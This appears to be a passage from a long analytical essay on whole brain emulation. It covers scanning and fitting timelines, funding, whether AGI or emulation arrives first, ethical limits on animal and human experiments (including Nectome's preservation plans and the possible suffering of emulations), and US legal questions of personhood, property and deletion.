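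Animal experiments make a complete surprise less likely. Builders will probably test their methods on a fly or a fish and then on a mouse before they risk a human scan, and each success would be a public warning. The warning could still be short if a human connectome and enough computers already existed when the first mouse emulation worked, because the builders would then only have to adapt the method to human neurons. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* says it is unclear whether scanning or the rules for how neurons change will take longest, because nobody knows how many measurements those rules require.

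## How far more money or more capable AI could shorten the work

Extra money shortens a job when many people or machines can share it. Imaging is the clearest case, because each block of tissue can go to a different microscope. If fast light microscopes reach the resolution they need, imaging a human brain will take 16,000 scope-years, so 16,000 microscopes could finish in a year. But the chemical preparation takes several weeks however many microscopes are waiting. The whole scan therefore takes roughly

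T = C + W/M

where C is the preparation time, W the scope-years of imaging and M the number of microscopes. If preparation takes a month:

| Microscopes | Imaging | Whole scan | Cost of components |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 12 months | 13 months | $1–2 billion |
| 64,000 | 3 months | 4 months | $4–8 billion |
| 192,000 | 1 month | 2 months | $12–24 billion |
| 384,000 | 2 weeks | 6 weeks | $24–48 billion |

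The costs are scaled up from an estimate for the one-year scan in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* The last doubling of the number of microscopes costs as much as all the earlier microscopes together and saves two weeks.

Other steps respond to different kinds of help:

| Work | What would speed it up | What would still hold it back |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging and tissue processing | More microscopes, technicians and robots | Weeks of chemical preparation |
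| Running the model | More chips | Communication between chips |
| Tracing neurons | Better software | Damaged tissue and missing slices |
| Fitting the model | Better software | Parameters that the data can't determine |
| Measuring update rules | More equipment, better choice of experiments | One to three months for each batch of neurons to mature |
| Testing on animals | Faster scans and analysis | Each round has to finish before the next can use its results |

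Money alone isn't enough to trace a human brain, because the work would take far more proofreaders than anyone could hire. Software such as PATHFINDER has to do most of it.

Fitting is different, because no program can determine which of two sets of parameters is right if both produce the same recording. But AI could choose an experiment that would distinguish them. If better choices reduced the measurements needed for the update rules from a hundred million to a million, the cost would fall from $5–10 billion to about $100 million, though the neurons would still take as long to grow.

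### The size of the field

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on brain emulation. Including people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software, the total is probably no more than 5,000. Scanning a human brain in one year would alone employ 1,500 to 4,000 people at the peak, including those building the microscopes.

Funding for brain emulation is hard to measure. The State of Brain Emulation Report summary puts worldwide spending on basic neuroscience at about $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years, mostly in small academic grants. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that spending on emulation itself is probably in the low tens of millions a year. That figure must leave out most public spending on wiring diagrams, since NIH's BRAIN CONNECTS programme alone averages about $30 million a year. *BRAIN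 Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)* still invites proposals for faster mapping technology, with deadlines in July 2026 and February 2027 and no fixed limit on budgets.

Some of the private money goes to focused research organisations, non-profits that pursue one technical goal for a limited time. *Funding and Framing Impact in the Neuro Frontier* gives their typical budget as $50 million to $100 million over five to seven years. E11 Bio, which developed the protein barcodes, is one of these organisations. Its *Scalable brain circuit mapping for transformative neuroscience* states its goal of making maps of whole mammalian brains radically cheaper. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists Eric and Wendy Schmidt, James Fickel and two foundations as supporters but gives no amounts. Zanichelli and colleagues think such organisations may suit large engineering projects better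 than university laboratories do.

Eon Systems, the company behind the embodied fly, raised a $3.5 million seed round, according to its investor Untapped Ventures. It may have raised more since. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body* reports that Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, or by about 2028. Besides money, Eon would need a wiring diagram of the mouse brain, which nobody expects to have by then. BRAIN CONNECTS hopes to have scanned a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028.

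Investors put far more money into brain-computer interfaces than into brain emulation. These devices exchange signals with a living brain and could reach a medical market sooner. PL Neuro's *BCI Funding Index* (2026) counts $4.32 billion in financing and commitments for 31 companies. By contrast, Carboncopies, a non-profit that promotes emulation, offers $100,000 for the first convincing demonstration of decoding a memory from a static map of a brain.

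The State of Brain Emulation Report summary suggests what larger sums could buy:

| Budget | Possible projects |
|---|---|
| $1 million | Labelling about 100 kinds of molecule in brain tissue |
| $10 million | Mapping 10 mm³ of mouse brain, or recording and scanning 5–20 insects |
| $100 million | An insect emulation project, or a first mouse connectome |
| $1 billion | A mouse emulation project, or partial human connectomes |
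| $10 billion or more | An international human emulation project, in about a decade or more |

The $100 million insect project looks like the best use of early money because it could show what a human scan has to record before anyone orders thousands of microscopes. Spending the largest sum first would be a mistake because researchers don't yet know what to record, and a field of 500 people would need years to hire staff and build laboratories.

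### A timetable after human-level AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do the intellectual work people do. How soon could a human emulation follow if AGI appeared tomorrow? *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* answers with a timetable in which AI makes tracing nearly free and builders have about $10 billion for equipment. Three steps remain, and they mostly have to happen in order:

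1. **Learning the update rules (3–12 months).** If molecular simulations can replace most experiments, two batches of neurons may be enough, one to derive the rules and one to check them. That would take three to six months. Otherwise, builders would need three or four batches and up to a year.
2. **Testing the method on mice (2–4 months).** Builders scan at least one mouse, run the model and compare its behaviour with the animal's. The timetable allows for one or two rounds of corrections.
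3. **Scanning a person (2–4 months).** This covers tissue preparation, imaging and reconstruction, with enough equipment to process many blocks at once.

These total 7 to 20 months, although the essay's summary gives about six months if everything works, and quite possibly more than a year.

The timetable depends on several things going unusually well. Finishing the imaging in three months would take 64,000 microscopes, but the world now makes only a few hundred research light-sheet and confocal microscopes a year. In the essay, factories build them while researchers work out the update rules, so production would have to rise more than a hundredfold within a year. Manufacturers would also have to start before the mouse tests showed what the microscopes need to detect.

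The shortest version of the first step relies on simulating the molecules inside synapses. Each simulated measurement now costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a laboratory one, or between $30,000 and $1 million, so a million would cost at least $30 billion. A big advantage of simulations is that researchers can follow a synapse continuously instead of fixing a new batch of cells for every moment they want to see. AI could also find cheaper simulation algorithms, whereas it can't make neurons mature much faster. But the essay gives no evidence that the necessary savings are possible.

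Failed tests would add more time than any of this. Suppose learning the rules takes six batches of three months each, the mouse stage takes five rounds of two months each, a monkey stage takes a year, and the first human scan fails, so builders need two scans of four months each. The total is four years. The timetable also excludes testing the human emulation after the scan. Testing it through four weeks of simulated life would add four weeks at real-time speed, or about six days at five times that speed.

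The essay also measures its timeline from AGI but assigns much of the work to "superintelligent AI", which is far more capable than people. A system that only matched human experts would work faster and in many copies, but it might repeat their wrong guesses about which molecules matter. If the money is available, one to four years after superintelligence seems a reasonable range, but the work could take considerably longer after AGI alone.

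### Would AI's gains multiply?

Schons doubts that more money or more capable AI would shorten the work. He expects AI to speed up parts of it enormously, but he points out that emulation involves dozens of steps that depend on one another, and that chemistry and physics limit the speed of many of them. Much of the laboratory skill also takes years of practice to learn.

Suppose scanning takes four years, tracing five and fitting three, one after another, for a total of 12 years. If AI makes tracing 80 times faster and fitting 10 times faster, they take about three weeks and four months. The project still takes almost four and a half years because scanning hasn't changed. Speedups in consecutive stages don't multiply, and the whole project gets less than three times faster.

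New discoveries could also add work faster than AI removes it. Schons mentions that an accurate model of a neuron may require hundreds of molecular labels. Even 100 labels, at five per imaging pass, would take 20 passes and raise the human brain scan from 16,000 scope-years to 320,000. Present methods reach only about 20 labels, so using 100 would also require new chemistry.

Schons forecasts research under roughly present conditions, while the post-AGI timetable starts with a much more powerful AI and a large budget, so the two disagree less than their dates suggest. Both treat physical work as the limit, and the timeline depends mostly on how many times builders have to repeat that work.

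### The best case for a faster path

A faster path is most plausible if researchers finish much of the slow work before very capable AI arrives. They could validate a fly or fish emulation, map a mouse brain and begin measuring the update rules. AI could then start from those results.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that $100 million spent before AGI would bring a later emulation forward by only about a week, because AI would redo most of the work. This is hard to reconcile with the essay's own budget, in which $100 million buys a million measurements of neurons in about a year. If those were the right measurements, they could shorten the first step by months. But nobody knows whether a million is enough or which ones to make, so early spending might also save no time.

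AI might also find a faster way to scan. X-ray ptychography, which reconstructs an image from the way X-rays scatter, can show details finer than 40 nanometres in fixed tissue without slicing it. So far researchers have used it only on pieces tens of micrometres across, and at the speed of those scans, a human brain would take millions of years. Another method gives each neuron a unique genetic sequence, so that a DNA sequencer can read the connections. This would require infecting every neuron in a living brain, and it doesn't record the shapes and molecules an emulation needs.

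According to the essay, even a superintelligence is unlikely to find a fundamentally better method. This is persuasive for living brains, where scattering and heat set hard limits, but much less so for dead tissue. If light microscopes became another ten times faster, a three-month scan would need 6,400 of them instead of 64,000, and no known physical law rules out that improvement.

### Whether AGI or emulation comes first

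*Will whole brain emulation arrive before other forms of AGI?* reports that researchers usually think the first AGI won't come from emulation. How confident one should be in this view depends on whose AGI forecast one accepts.

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* forecasts that AGI will arrive within 20 years, and probably within 5 to 10 (2031 to 2036). AI researchers in a survey that Sarma and colleagues discuss in their RAND report gave a later median date, 2047, for machines that outperform people at every task.

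The table compares these dates with Schons's optimistic estimate of the late 2040s for a human emulation. Its last column adds one to four years to each AGI date, assuming that superintelligence and generous funding follow immediately.

| AGI forecast | Order if AI gives no special help | Emulation if AI speeds up the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2031–2036 (essay) | AGI first by 10 years or more | 2032–2040 |
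| 2047 (survey of AI researchers) | Too close to call | 2048–2051 |

Early AGI could therefore speed up emulation, even though emulation would then come second. AGI is more likely to come first. Under the 2047 forecast, emulation could come first only if Schons's optimistic date holds. With Sandberg's median of 2064, AGI comes first in both rows. The survey's other median, 2116 for the full automation of labour, would reverse that order, but AGI doesn't require machines to do every physical job. A cautious forecast for AI also fits poorly with an optimistic one for emulation, since slow progress in AI would probably slow tracing and model fitting as well.

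An AI that could do only intellectual work might design experiments and trace neurons but still need people to stain tissue and run the microscopes. Once AI can do most intellectual work more cheaply than an emulation could, it may be hard to find anyone willing to spend $10 billion on building an emulation. The last column gives a date by which emulation could be possible, which may be well before anyone pays for it.

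Research on emulation could itself bring AGI forward. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that a partly successful project would probably give AI developers useful ideas without producing an emulation. The effect may be small. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* estimates that a $100 million investment would bring AGI forward by about a day, because neuroscience now contributes little to AI. If the effect grew in proportion to spending, a $10 billion programme would bring it forward by about three months. That is too little to change whether emulation or AGI comes first under any of these forecasts, unless studying the brain reveals an idea that AI developers badly need and can't find elsewhere.

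## Ethical limits on the animal and human experiments along the way

Plans for human emulation call for testing the method on animals first, because researchers can record an animal's neurons, then kill it and scan the same brain. Experiments on fish larvae would show which molecules a model needs, and experiments on mice would show whether software can infer the behaviour of unrecorded neurons. A monkey might come next, since its cortex is much more like ours.

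The mouse experiments would be invasive and fatal. Researchers would replace part of a mouse's skull with a window, inject viruses that make its neurons glow, and record the neurons' activity for weeks with the mouse's head clamped. They would then anaesthetise the mouse and pump fixative through its blood vessels. The State of Brain Emulation Report summary warns that ethical constraints grow as the work moves to mice and people.

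### What animal-research rules cover

In the European Union, Directive 2010/63 protects live vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act does not cover mice and rats bred for research. A separate policy covers all live vertebrates, but only in work funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health.

| Subject | EU directive | US federal rules |
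|---|---|---|
| Worm or fruit fly | No | No |
| Zebrafish larva | Yes, once it can feed itself, at about five days old | Yes, after hatching, if the Public Health Service pays |
| Laboratory mouse | Yes | Yes, if the Public Health Service pays |
| Monkey | Yes, with extra restrictions | Yes |
| Emulation of any of these | No | No |

A privately funded American company could therefore try to emulate a mouse without any federal animal-welfare rule requiring a committee to review its experiments on live mice.

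These rules would slow the recording and scanning of animals, though probably not by much. European authorities have 40 working days, or about eight weeks, to decide on a complete application. The fastest timetables allow the same time for a whole round of mouse tests, but one authorisation can last five years and cover many rounds. Laboratories already use millions of mice a year, so a few hundred more would add little to the total.

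Experiments on monkeys face tighter limits. The directive allows them only for certain purposes, and only if no other species would be suitable. It bans experiments on great apes with very rare exceptions, which nearly rules out testing on chimpanzees, the animals most like us.

None of these rules cover software. The European directive might even encourage painful experiments on emulations, because it requires researchers to use methods without live animals wherever possible. An accurate mouse emulation would count as such a method, including for experiments that authorities would consider too painful for a living mouse.

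### Sandberg's principle for emulated animals

Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of an emulated animal by analogy with the real one. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An emulation has essentially the same internal causal structure as the brain it copies.
2. If that structure is what produces pain in the animal, the emulation can feel pain too.
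3. Nobody knows whether it is, and no available test can settle the question.
4. Hurting a mouse that can feel is worse than taking unnecessary care over one that can't.
5. Researchers should therefore assume that an emulation could have the mental properties of the original, and treat it accordingly.

According to BioEdge, mistreating an emulated animal in a laboratory would be as wrong as mistreating the living one. In a talk, *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), Sandberg calls for a code of ethics for virtual lab animals and suggests that an experiment too painful for a living animal may also be too painful for its emulation. According to his publisher's summary, *Can software suffer?* (2014), he also asks how researchers could guarantee emulations a good quality of life. For a mouse, this would presumably mean a decent virtual body and a tolerable environment.

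Some protections are easier to provide in software. Builders could silence the neurons that carry pain signals without a drug's side effects, although the emulation would then no longer match the animal in that respect. They could also program the emulation to stop whenever activity in those neurons passed a limit.

Running an emulation slowly also gives people more time to intervene if it is in distress. At 1/65 of natural speed, a minute of distress takes more than an hour to compute. An emulation running at five times natural speed would suffer for five minutes in the minute a person takes to react.

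### A worm, a mouse and a faulty mouse

Under Sandberg's principle, researchers could cut open or kill an emulated worm without anyone's permission, because they can already do so to a living one. The principle therefore wouldn't slow this stage of the work.

Small models of larger animals are harder to judge. CyberChild, a simulated infant, had only 21 neurons in each brain region, but the regions formed a network resembling a whole organism's. It didn't emulate any particular infant or reproduce an infant's brain, so comparing it with a real infant gives no clear answer.

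With a mouse, the principle starts to affect the modelling itself, because builders have to run a model many times to fit it. If fitting a mouse takes 10,000 runs of ten seconds each, the runs add up to about 28 hours of simulated life. A regulator would have to decide whether to count this as one mouse living for 28 hours or 10,000 mice living for ten seconds each. Treating each run as a new animal needing its own approval would make fitting unworkable. A single approval for the whole series, with limits on pain, would delay the work by a few weeks.

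If the fitting goes wrong, the model's pain neurons could fire constantly. The emulation is then more like a strain of mice with a genetic defect that makes them suffer, so treating it like the healthy mouse it came from would miss the problem. European law requires approval to create such a strain, because the harm is foreseeable even if nobody intends it. Builders can foresee that some early emulations will be faulty, so they could plan for this in the same way.

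Pain in a faulty emulation could be difficult to detect. An emulated mouse with broken motor control might be unable to squeal or pull away. Its builders could read the activity of every neuron, but they would need to know which activity indicates pain in a brain that does not work normally.

### The objection that software can't feel

Many people would object that all of this confuses a model with the thing it models. In *Can Computers Think?*, the philosopher John Searle argues against the view that any machine running the right program has a mind, even one built from beer cans. He says a program only manipulates symbols by formal rules, which can't by itself give the symbols meaning. On his view, just as simulating a storm doesn't get anyone wet, simulating a brain in pain needn't cause any pain.

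Sandberg's argument needs only a reasonable chance that Searle is wrong. If there is a one-in-five chance that an emulated mouse feels pain, then 1,000 painful runs cause as much expected suffering as the same experiment on 200 living mice. If the chance is one in a thousand, 1,000 runs are equivalent to one living mouse, but software is easy to copy, and a million runs would be equivalent to 1,000. Ignoring the risk would require extreme confidence in Searle's argument, which philosophers have disputed for decades.

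Sandberg's principle of treating emulations like animals works well as a limit on how badly anyone may treat an emulation, but it is a poor guide to choosing between an emulation and an animal. If a laboratory could do a painful experiment on either 1,000 living mice or 1,000 emulated ones, and there were a one-in-five chance that the emulated mice would suffer as living mice do, using emulations would cut the expected suffering by 80%. A rule that treats the two alike gives the laboratory no reason to switch.

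The choice also comes late. As Gizmodo points out, researchers need experiments on living animals to make an emulation accurate in the first place.

### The first human subject

Scanning a human brain destroys it, so the first subject must either be dead already or die in the process. A living volunteer would give the best tissue. But American assisted-dying laws require patients to take the lethal drug themselves, so a surgeon who pumped fixative into a living person would be killing them, even if the person was dying and had asked for it. Preservation therefore has to wait until after death.

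US regulations on human research define a human subject as a living individual, so scanning a dead donor's brain would fall mainly under body donation law, without review by an ethics committee. The resulting emulation might not count as a living individual either, so an experiment that could create a suffering person might need less review than a drug trial.

Researchers who grow human brain tissue have a similar problem. *Toward Global Oversight of Human Neural Organoid and Assembloid Research* (2026), the report of a conference at Asilomar in California, argues that existing oversight of this tissue is inadequate. It also asks what donors should know about how researchers might use their cells. Brain donors would need to know much more, including whether anyone might try to run an emulation of them.

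Valid consent requires some idea of the risks. Builders who had emulated only mice couldn't tell a volunteer how likely the emulation was to wake up confused or in pain. Successfully emulating a monkey would give them a better estimate. Skipping the monkey to save a year would transfer some of the risk to the first person emulated.

### Nectome

In March 2018, MIT Technology Review's *A startup is pitching a mind-uploading service that is “100 percent fatal”* described a plan by the brain preservation company Nectome to put terminally ill people under general anaesthesia, connect them to a heart-lung machine and pump preservatives into the arteries in their necks while they were still alive. The company had consulted lawyers and believed that California's assisted-dying law allowed the procedure. That seems doubtful, since the law requires patients to take the lethal drug themselves.

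The service wasn't yet for sale, but 25 people had paid refundable deposits of $10,000 to join a waiting list. Hayworth, whose foundation had just awarded Nectome's technique a prize, supported the science and said he would probably choose the procedure himself if he were dying. But he worried that the company might appear to be enticing people to kill themselves. He wanted it to publish its protocol in a medical journal before selling anything, so that doctors and ethicists could discuss it. He thought the waiting list might already have crossed a line.

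MIT, whose researchers were working with Nectome under a federal grant, soon withdrew. The MIT Media Lab explained that nobody knew which molecules a method had to preserve to keep a person's memories, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness. Deposits had passed $200,000 by then, according to *MIT Ends Contract With Nectome, the 100% Fatal Brain Freeze Startup* (Korosec, 2018). Nectome's founders told Live Science that they didn't plan to attempt the procedure any time soon.

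The dispute also set back the joint project, which aimed to combine Nectome's chemistry with expansion microscopy in mouse brains and could have helped with imaging. About a third of the $960,000 grant was paying for work at MIT.

Nectome now plans to begin preservation only after an assisted death, which avoids the most serious objection. The number of people who could choose this is growing. The Petrie-Flom Center's *New York Enacts Medical Aid in Dying* (2026) counts New York as the 14th American jurisdiction to allow assisted dying, and says that 100 million Americans live in states with such laws. Doctors seem fairly open to preservation. In the 2025 survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 58% agreed that it could be consistent with compassionate care, while 20% disagreed.

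The plan doesn't fully answer Hayworth's worry about enticement. Song (2026) explains in *Less Dead* that Nectome doesn't accept people who die naturally. Clients will therefore probably die weeks or months earlier than they otherwise would. They also have to choose an assisted death while still mentally competent, which rules out most people with advanced dementia.

Nectome opened limited pre-sales in March 2026, about a week after posting a preprint of its pig experiments and without waiting for a journal to publish them. A critic in the comments on *Less Dead* points out that the study used only five pigs, and that preservation failed in the first two because of misplaced tubes. Song says the company has the evidence to show that it preserves all the information needed for revival. A client who relied on this claim would be much more optimistic than the neuroscientists who put the chance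 of recovering even some memories at 41%.

No client has yet undergone the procedure. Hoodline reported in May that Nectome planned to invite volunteers to Oregon within months and would require them to donate their bodies and brains for research. In October, Costandi (2026) wrote in *Afterlife* that the company still didn't provide the service. The terms matter for emulation because someone who donates a brain for research may have agreed to let scientists slice it, while someone who pays for storage may want it kept whole.

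### Consenting for someone who doesn't exist yet

Nectome plans to ask clients in advance whether anyone may scan their brains destructively to upload them. Song suggests that a client could, for example, forbid it, allow it after 100 years if nothing else has worked, or allow it once 1,000 other people have done it and liked the result.

That last option is sensible for any one client, but if every preserved person chose it, builders would have no permission to scan any of the stored brains. The first subject has to be someone willing to take a much bigger risk than most clients would accept.

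Even a willing donor can't settle everything in advance. Participants in medical research can normally withdraw at any time. An emulation couldn't undo the scan, but it could ask its builders to stop running it, or to keep it running. The donor might have left instructions about when to pause the emulation and how many copies to make, much as patients leave instructions in case they fall into a coma. But if the emulation is conscious, it has to live with those instructions, and it may no longer agree with them.

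Consent is even less clear for a generic emulation. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes a hypothetical company that has emulated flies, mice and rhesus monkeys and then builds a human emulation called Emma from the scans of thousands of volunteers. All the volunteers agreed to have their brains scanned, but Emma isn't any of them, so none of them could say what she would want.

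### Early versions that suffer

Emma starts out barely coherent, because her brain is an average of many people's. After a long period of trial and error, she enters a state resembling a dream or psychosis, in which she plausibly has sensations and emotions. She can think clearly only after much more adjustment. Her makers then test her by deceiving her and erasing her memory whenever she makes a choice they dislike.

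Bradley and Saad conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating such a being, and that developers should wait until they have resolved the ethical problems. Their argument would apply even to a single emulation that spent one week in terror, though the scale of their story is far beyond any early project. At one stage, Emma has about ten million years of experience in just under two years, which at five times natural speed would take a million copies running at once.

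The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, quoted in Gizmodo, similarly argues that the first conscious machines might be like infants with severe mental disabilities. No ethics committee would let anyone deliberately create such infants, and the machines would also have nobody to represent them on the committee.

An emulation copied from one healthy adult should start in a better state than Emma, because its parts already fit together. It could still go wrong if the builders had inferred its synapses badly. They could reduce the risk by testing brain regions separately, or by starting the emulation in a state like deep anaesthesia and checking its activity before waking it. Both precautions would lengthen testing and would miss any fault that appeared only when the whole brain was awake.

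People who could describe their distress would at least be easier to help than mice. Chomanski, who builds on Sandberg's work, looks for ways to protect human-like and animal emulations separately.

### Why switching it off doesn't settle the matter

Sandberg thinks it may not always be permissible to stop an emulation that is suffering. In a passage that MercatorNet quotes, he argues that if it would be wrong to turn off life support for a person in the same condition, it would also be wrong to turn off the emulation. Builders could end up with many emulated "patients" to look after.

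Caring for failed emulations could cost enough to end the project. Running 100 of them at about $350 million each would cost $35 billion a year, while keeping all 100 paused in storage would cost $24 million to $72 million a year. Whether builders can afford to learn from repeated failures may therefore depend on whether it is ethical to pause an emulation for years.

Pausing an emulation seems fairly harmless if someone restarts it later, since no time passes from its point of view. A pause that never ends is much harder to tell apart from death. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg explains that death is usually bad for several reasons at once, including suffering and the permanent end of a person's experience and identity. With software, one of these harms can happen without the others. If builders delete an emulation and restore last week's backup, it loses a week of memories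 but carries on, which he calls a partial death.

Builders might treat a distressed emulation by restoring it from a backup made before the distress began. This would erase the memory of the distress, but the distress would still have happened, and the later version may have had a claim to continue. Bradley and Saad count wrongful destruction among the harms that an emulation could suffer during development. Someone who thinks that what matters is the survival of at least one copy would find deletion much easier to accept.

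A total ban on deleting or indefinitely pausing human emulations would affect the last stage of testing most. Builders would have to get the first version nearly right, so they would need to do much more work on animals first.

### How long would all this take?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how many years ethical limits would delay emulation. Sandberg did not model ethics separately in his timeline. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* leaves out moral status. Bradley and Saad call for a delay but don't say how long it should be.

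Song says Nectome worked from 2018 to 2025 on preserving brains under realistic conditions after death. The work took seven years partly because law and ethics forbid starting preservation while the patient is alive, and partly because the company had to make its surgery reliable. The restriction probably hasn't delayed emulation, because nobody could have scanned a whole human brain in 2025.

A year of monkey experiments would matter more if AI sped up the rest of the work, because it would add 4% to a 25-year programme but double the length of a one-year programme. Developers would then have more reason to skip the experiments and less time to learn how to recognise distress in an emulation.

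## Legal questions that a working emulation would raise

Suppose Ruth, a family doctor in the United States, agrees to have her brain preserved after her death. Decades later, a company scans it and runs an emulation that has her memories and answers patients' questions. Nobody wrote existing laws with such a case in mind, but courts would have to apply them until legislators changed them. Those laws would give the company almost complete control over the emulation.

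### Is the emulation a legal person?

A legal person doesn't have to be human. Companies, cities and even ships can be legal persons. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes two leading theories of legal personhood. On the orthodox theory, anything with legal rights or duties is a person, so almost anything could become one. The bundle theory treats personhood as a cluster of particular rights and duties, such as fundamental protections and liability for harm. This approach would suit an emulation quite well, because a legislature could protect it from deletion without giving it the right to vote.

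No court has recognised an AI as a person. In 2017, Saudi Arabia claimed to have given citizenship to a robot called Sophia, but Liebman notes that the government never released any documents to support this. American courts have consistently refused to recognise animals as persons, often adding that such a change is up to legislatures, and they would probably respond to Ruth's emulation in the same way.

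Four state legislatures have already acted:

| State | Year | What the law excludes | Would it cover Ruth's emulation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 2022 | AI, inanimate objects, animals and nature | Probably |
| North Dakota | 2023 | The same, from the general definition of "person" | Probably, where that definition applies |
| Utah | 2024 | AI, inanimate objects and nine other categories | Probably |
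| Tennessee | 2026 | AI, algorithms, software, hardware and any machine, from the definition of "person" | Yes, where that definition applies |

Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023) and Utah Code's *Legal Personhood* (2024) both use the term "artificial intelligence" without defining it. Ruth's emulation could argue that its intelligence isn't artificial, since it came from a human brain and nobody designed it. "Inanimate object" clearly covers the computer but may not cover a mind running on it. A judge would probably apply the bans anyway. Liebman quotes the sponsor of Utah's bill as saying that it "identifies 'personhood' as a human being, and that's it."

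Tennessee's wording leaves much less room for argument. According to the bill tracker FastDemocracy, the state's code no longer counts software programs and computer hardware, among other things, as a "person". The law took its final form in April 2026. LegiList's *SB 837* (2026) summarises a broader version that would also have excluded AI from the terms "life" and "natural person".

North Dakota's *House Bill No. 1361* changes only a definition. Liebman explains that lawmakers removed an outright ban before passing it, so a later statute could give emulations particular rights without repealing this one. Utah's much stricter law forbids courts, agencies and even the legislature from granting personhood, although a later legislature could repeal it like any other statute.

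More states may pass such laws. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) counts nine states that have passed or considered them, and reports that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list, which also includes weather. Oklahoma's House passed a bill 94 to 2, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved it in April. The bill seems to have gone no further, since High Plains Public Radio's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) describes a law on AI in schools as one of the state's only AI regulations.

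Courts could still overturn these laws. In its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), the Nonhuman Rights Project, an animal-rights group, argues that Utah's law is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026. Only federal courts, not state legislatures, could decide whether an emulation has rights under the US Constitution.

### Does it inherit Ruth's property and contracts?

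When Ruth dies, her estate pays her debts and her heirs receive the rest. Her marriage and her employment end, and her life insurer pays out. By the time the emulation runs, her house may have changed hands several times, and the emulation would have no claim to it even though it would remember buying it.

Ruth can't leave money to her emulation in her will, because a gift normally needs a legal person to receive it. Many states do allow trusts for purposes such as looking after a pet or maintaining a grave, and she might set one up to run her emulation. Some of those states stop enforcing a general-purpose trust after 21 years, so hers could expire before anyone scanned her brain. The money could also run out quickly, since $10 million would run the emulation for about ten days at $40,000 an hour. The same amount would pay for 14 to 42 years of storage, ignoring interest and changes in price.

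Someone could leave money to a company whose rules require it to look after an emulation. Idaho law expressly preserves the legal status of business entities that the state recognised before July 2022. A company could therefore own property and sign contracts for the emulation's benefit, though people would have to run it honestly.

If a court later recognised the emulation as Ruth, her heirs might have to return the house and her insurer might want its money back. Ten copies would make this worse, since each would have an equally good claim to the whole estate. Legislators could avoid the problem by recognising each emulation as a new person. Each would then have rights from the day it first ran, and nobody would have to reopen Ruth's estate.

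### Who owns the scan?

American courts don't treat a dead body as ordinary property. Relatives can decide on burial, and body donation laws let people give their organs or whole bodies to research. Once the company received Ruth's brain as a valid gift, her family would have little control over it. In 1990, California's highest court similarly held that a living patient didn't own the cells his doctors had removed and turned into a valuable product.

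The company would own its storage drives but have weaker rights over the information on them. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated microscope photographing tissue leaves little room for human creativity. Liebman cites a 2025 federal appeals decision that an AI can't be the author of a work under copyright law. The company would therefore have to rely mostly on secrecy and contracts. If someone leaked the scan, the company might struggle to stop a stranger who found it online from running another copy of Ruth.

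An Arkansas law suggests another approach. Under it, whoever supplies data to a generative AI tool owns the resulting trained model, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026). But an emulation isn't obviously a generative AI tool, and it's unclear whether the supplier would be Ruth, who provided the brain, or the company, which provided the images.

Data protection law wouldn't help Ruth much either. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation doesn't apply to data about the dead, although member countries can add their own rules. France, for example, lets people leave instructions about their data.

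The regulation does protect the living people whom Ruth remembers. European regulators advised in 2024 that an AI model trained on personal data doesn't automatically count as anonymous. By the same reasoning, an emulation that remembers a patient's illness may contain that patient's data. If the patient asked the company to erase the data, the company might not know which synapses held the memory, or how to remove it without damaging other memories.

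Laws on brain data mostly protect recordings of brain activity. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and information derived from it. Two years later, its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete data recorded from a former senator's brain. California's privacy law covers data that companies get by measuring the activity of a person's nervous system. Both provisions apply more clearly to recordings made during Ruth's life than to images of her dead brain, which show only its structure.

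UNESCO's member states adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It calls for protecting mental privacy and warns against using neurotechnology to monitor workers' productivity. A company running an emulation could monitor it far more closely than any headset could monitor an employee, because the company could read the state of every emulated neuron. But the recommendation was written to protect human beings, so governments would have to decide whether to extend it to emulations.

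### May the company copy, pause or delete it?

General American law wouldn't stop the company from copying files it lawfully holds. Ruth might have signed an agreement limiting the number of copies, but someone would have to enforce it. Her executor would probably have closed her estate decades earlier, and the emulation couldn't sue in its own name.

Laws on the use of a person's likeness offer a little protection. The law firm Orrick describes a Tennessee rule that lets people sue over the unauthorised use of a person's voice or likeness, or over software whose main purpose is to produce one. Heirs keep these rights for ten years after a death, and longer if they keep using them commercially. Ruth's heirs might be able to stop the company from giving the emulation her face and voice, but they probably couldn't stop it from running a copy that communicated only in text.

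Deleting the emulation wouldn't be homicide, because homicide laws protect human beings. If a hacker deleted it, prosecutors could charge the hacker with a computer crime, but the victim would be the company. Pausing it would legally be the same as switching off a server. If the company went bankrupt, its creditors could press for a sale of the scan, and the buyer might not have to keep the company's promises to Ruth.

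*Legal Personhood of Potential People* points out that Idaho and Utah, which deny personhood to AI, have also adopted laws declaring embryos to be people. One argument for protecting embryos is that they have the potential to become people. Anyone who accepts that argument would find it hard to deny protection to a paused emulation of an adult, because restarting it might produce someone with that adult's memories and plans.

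### Who answers for what it does?

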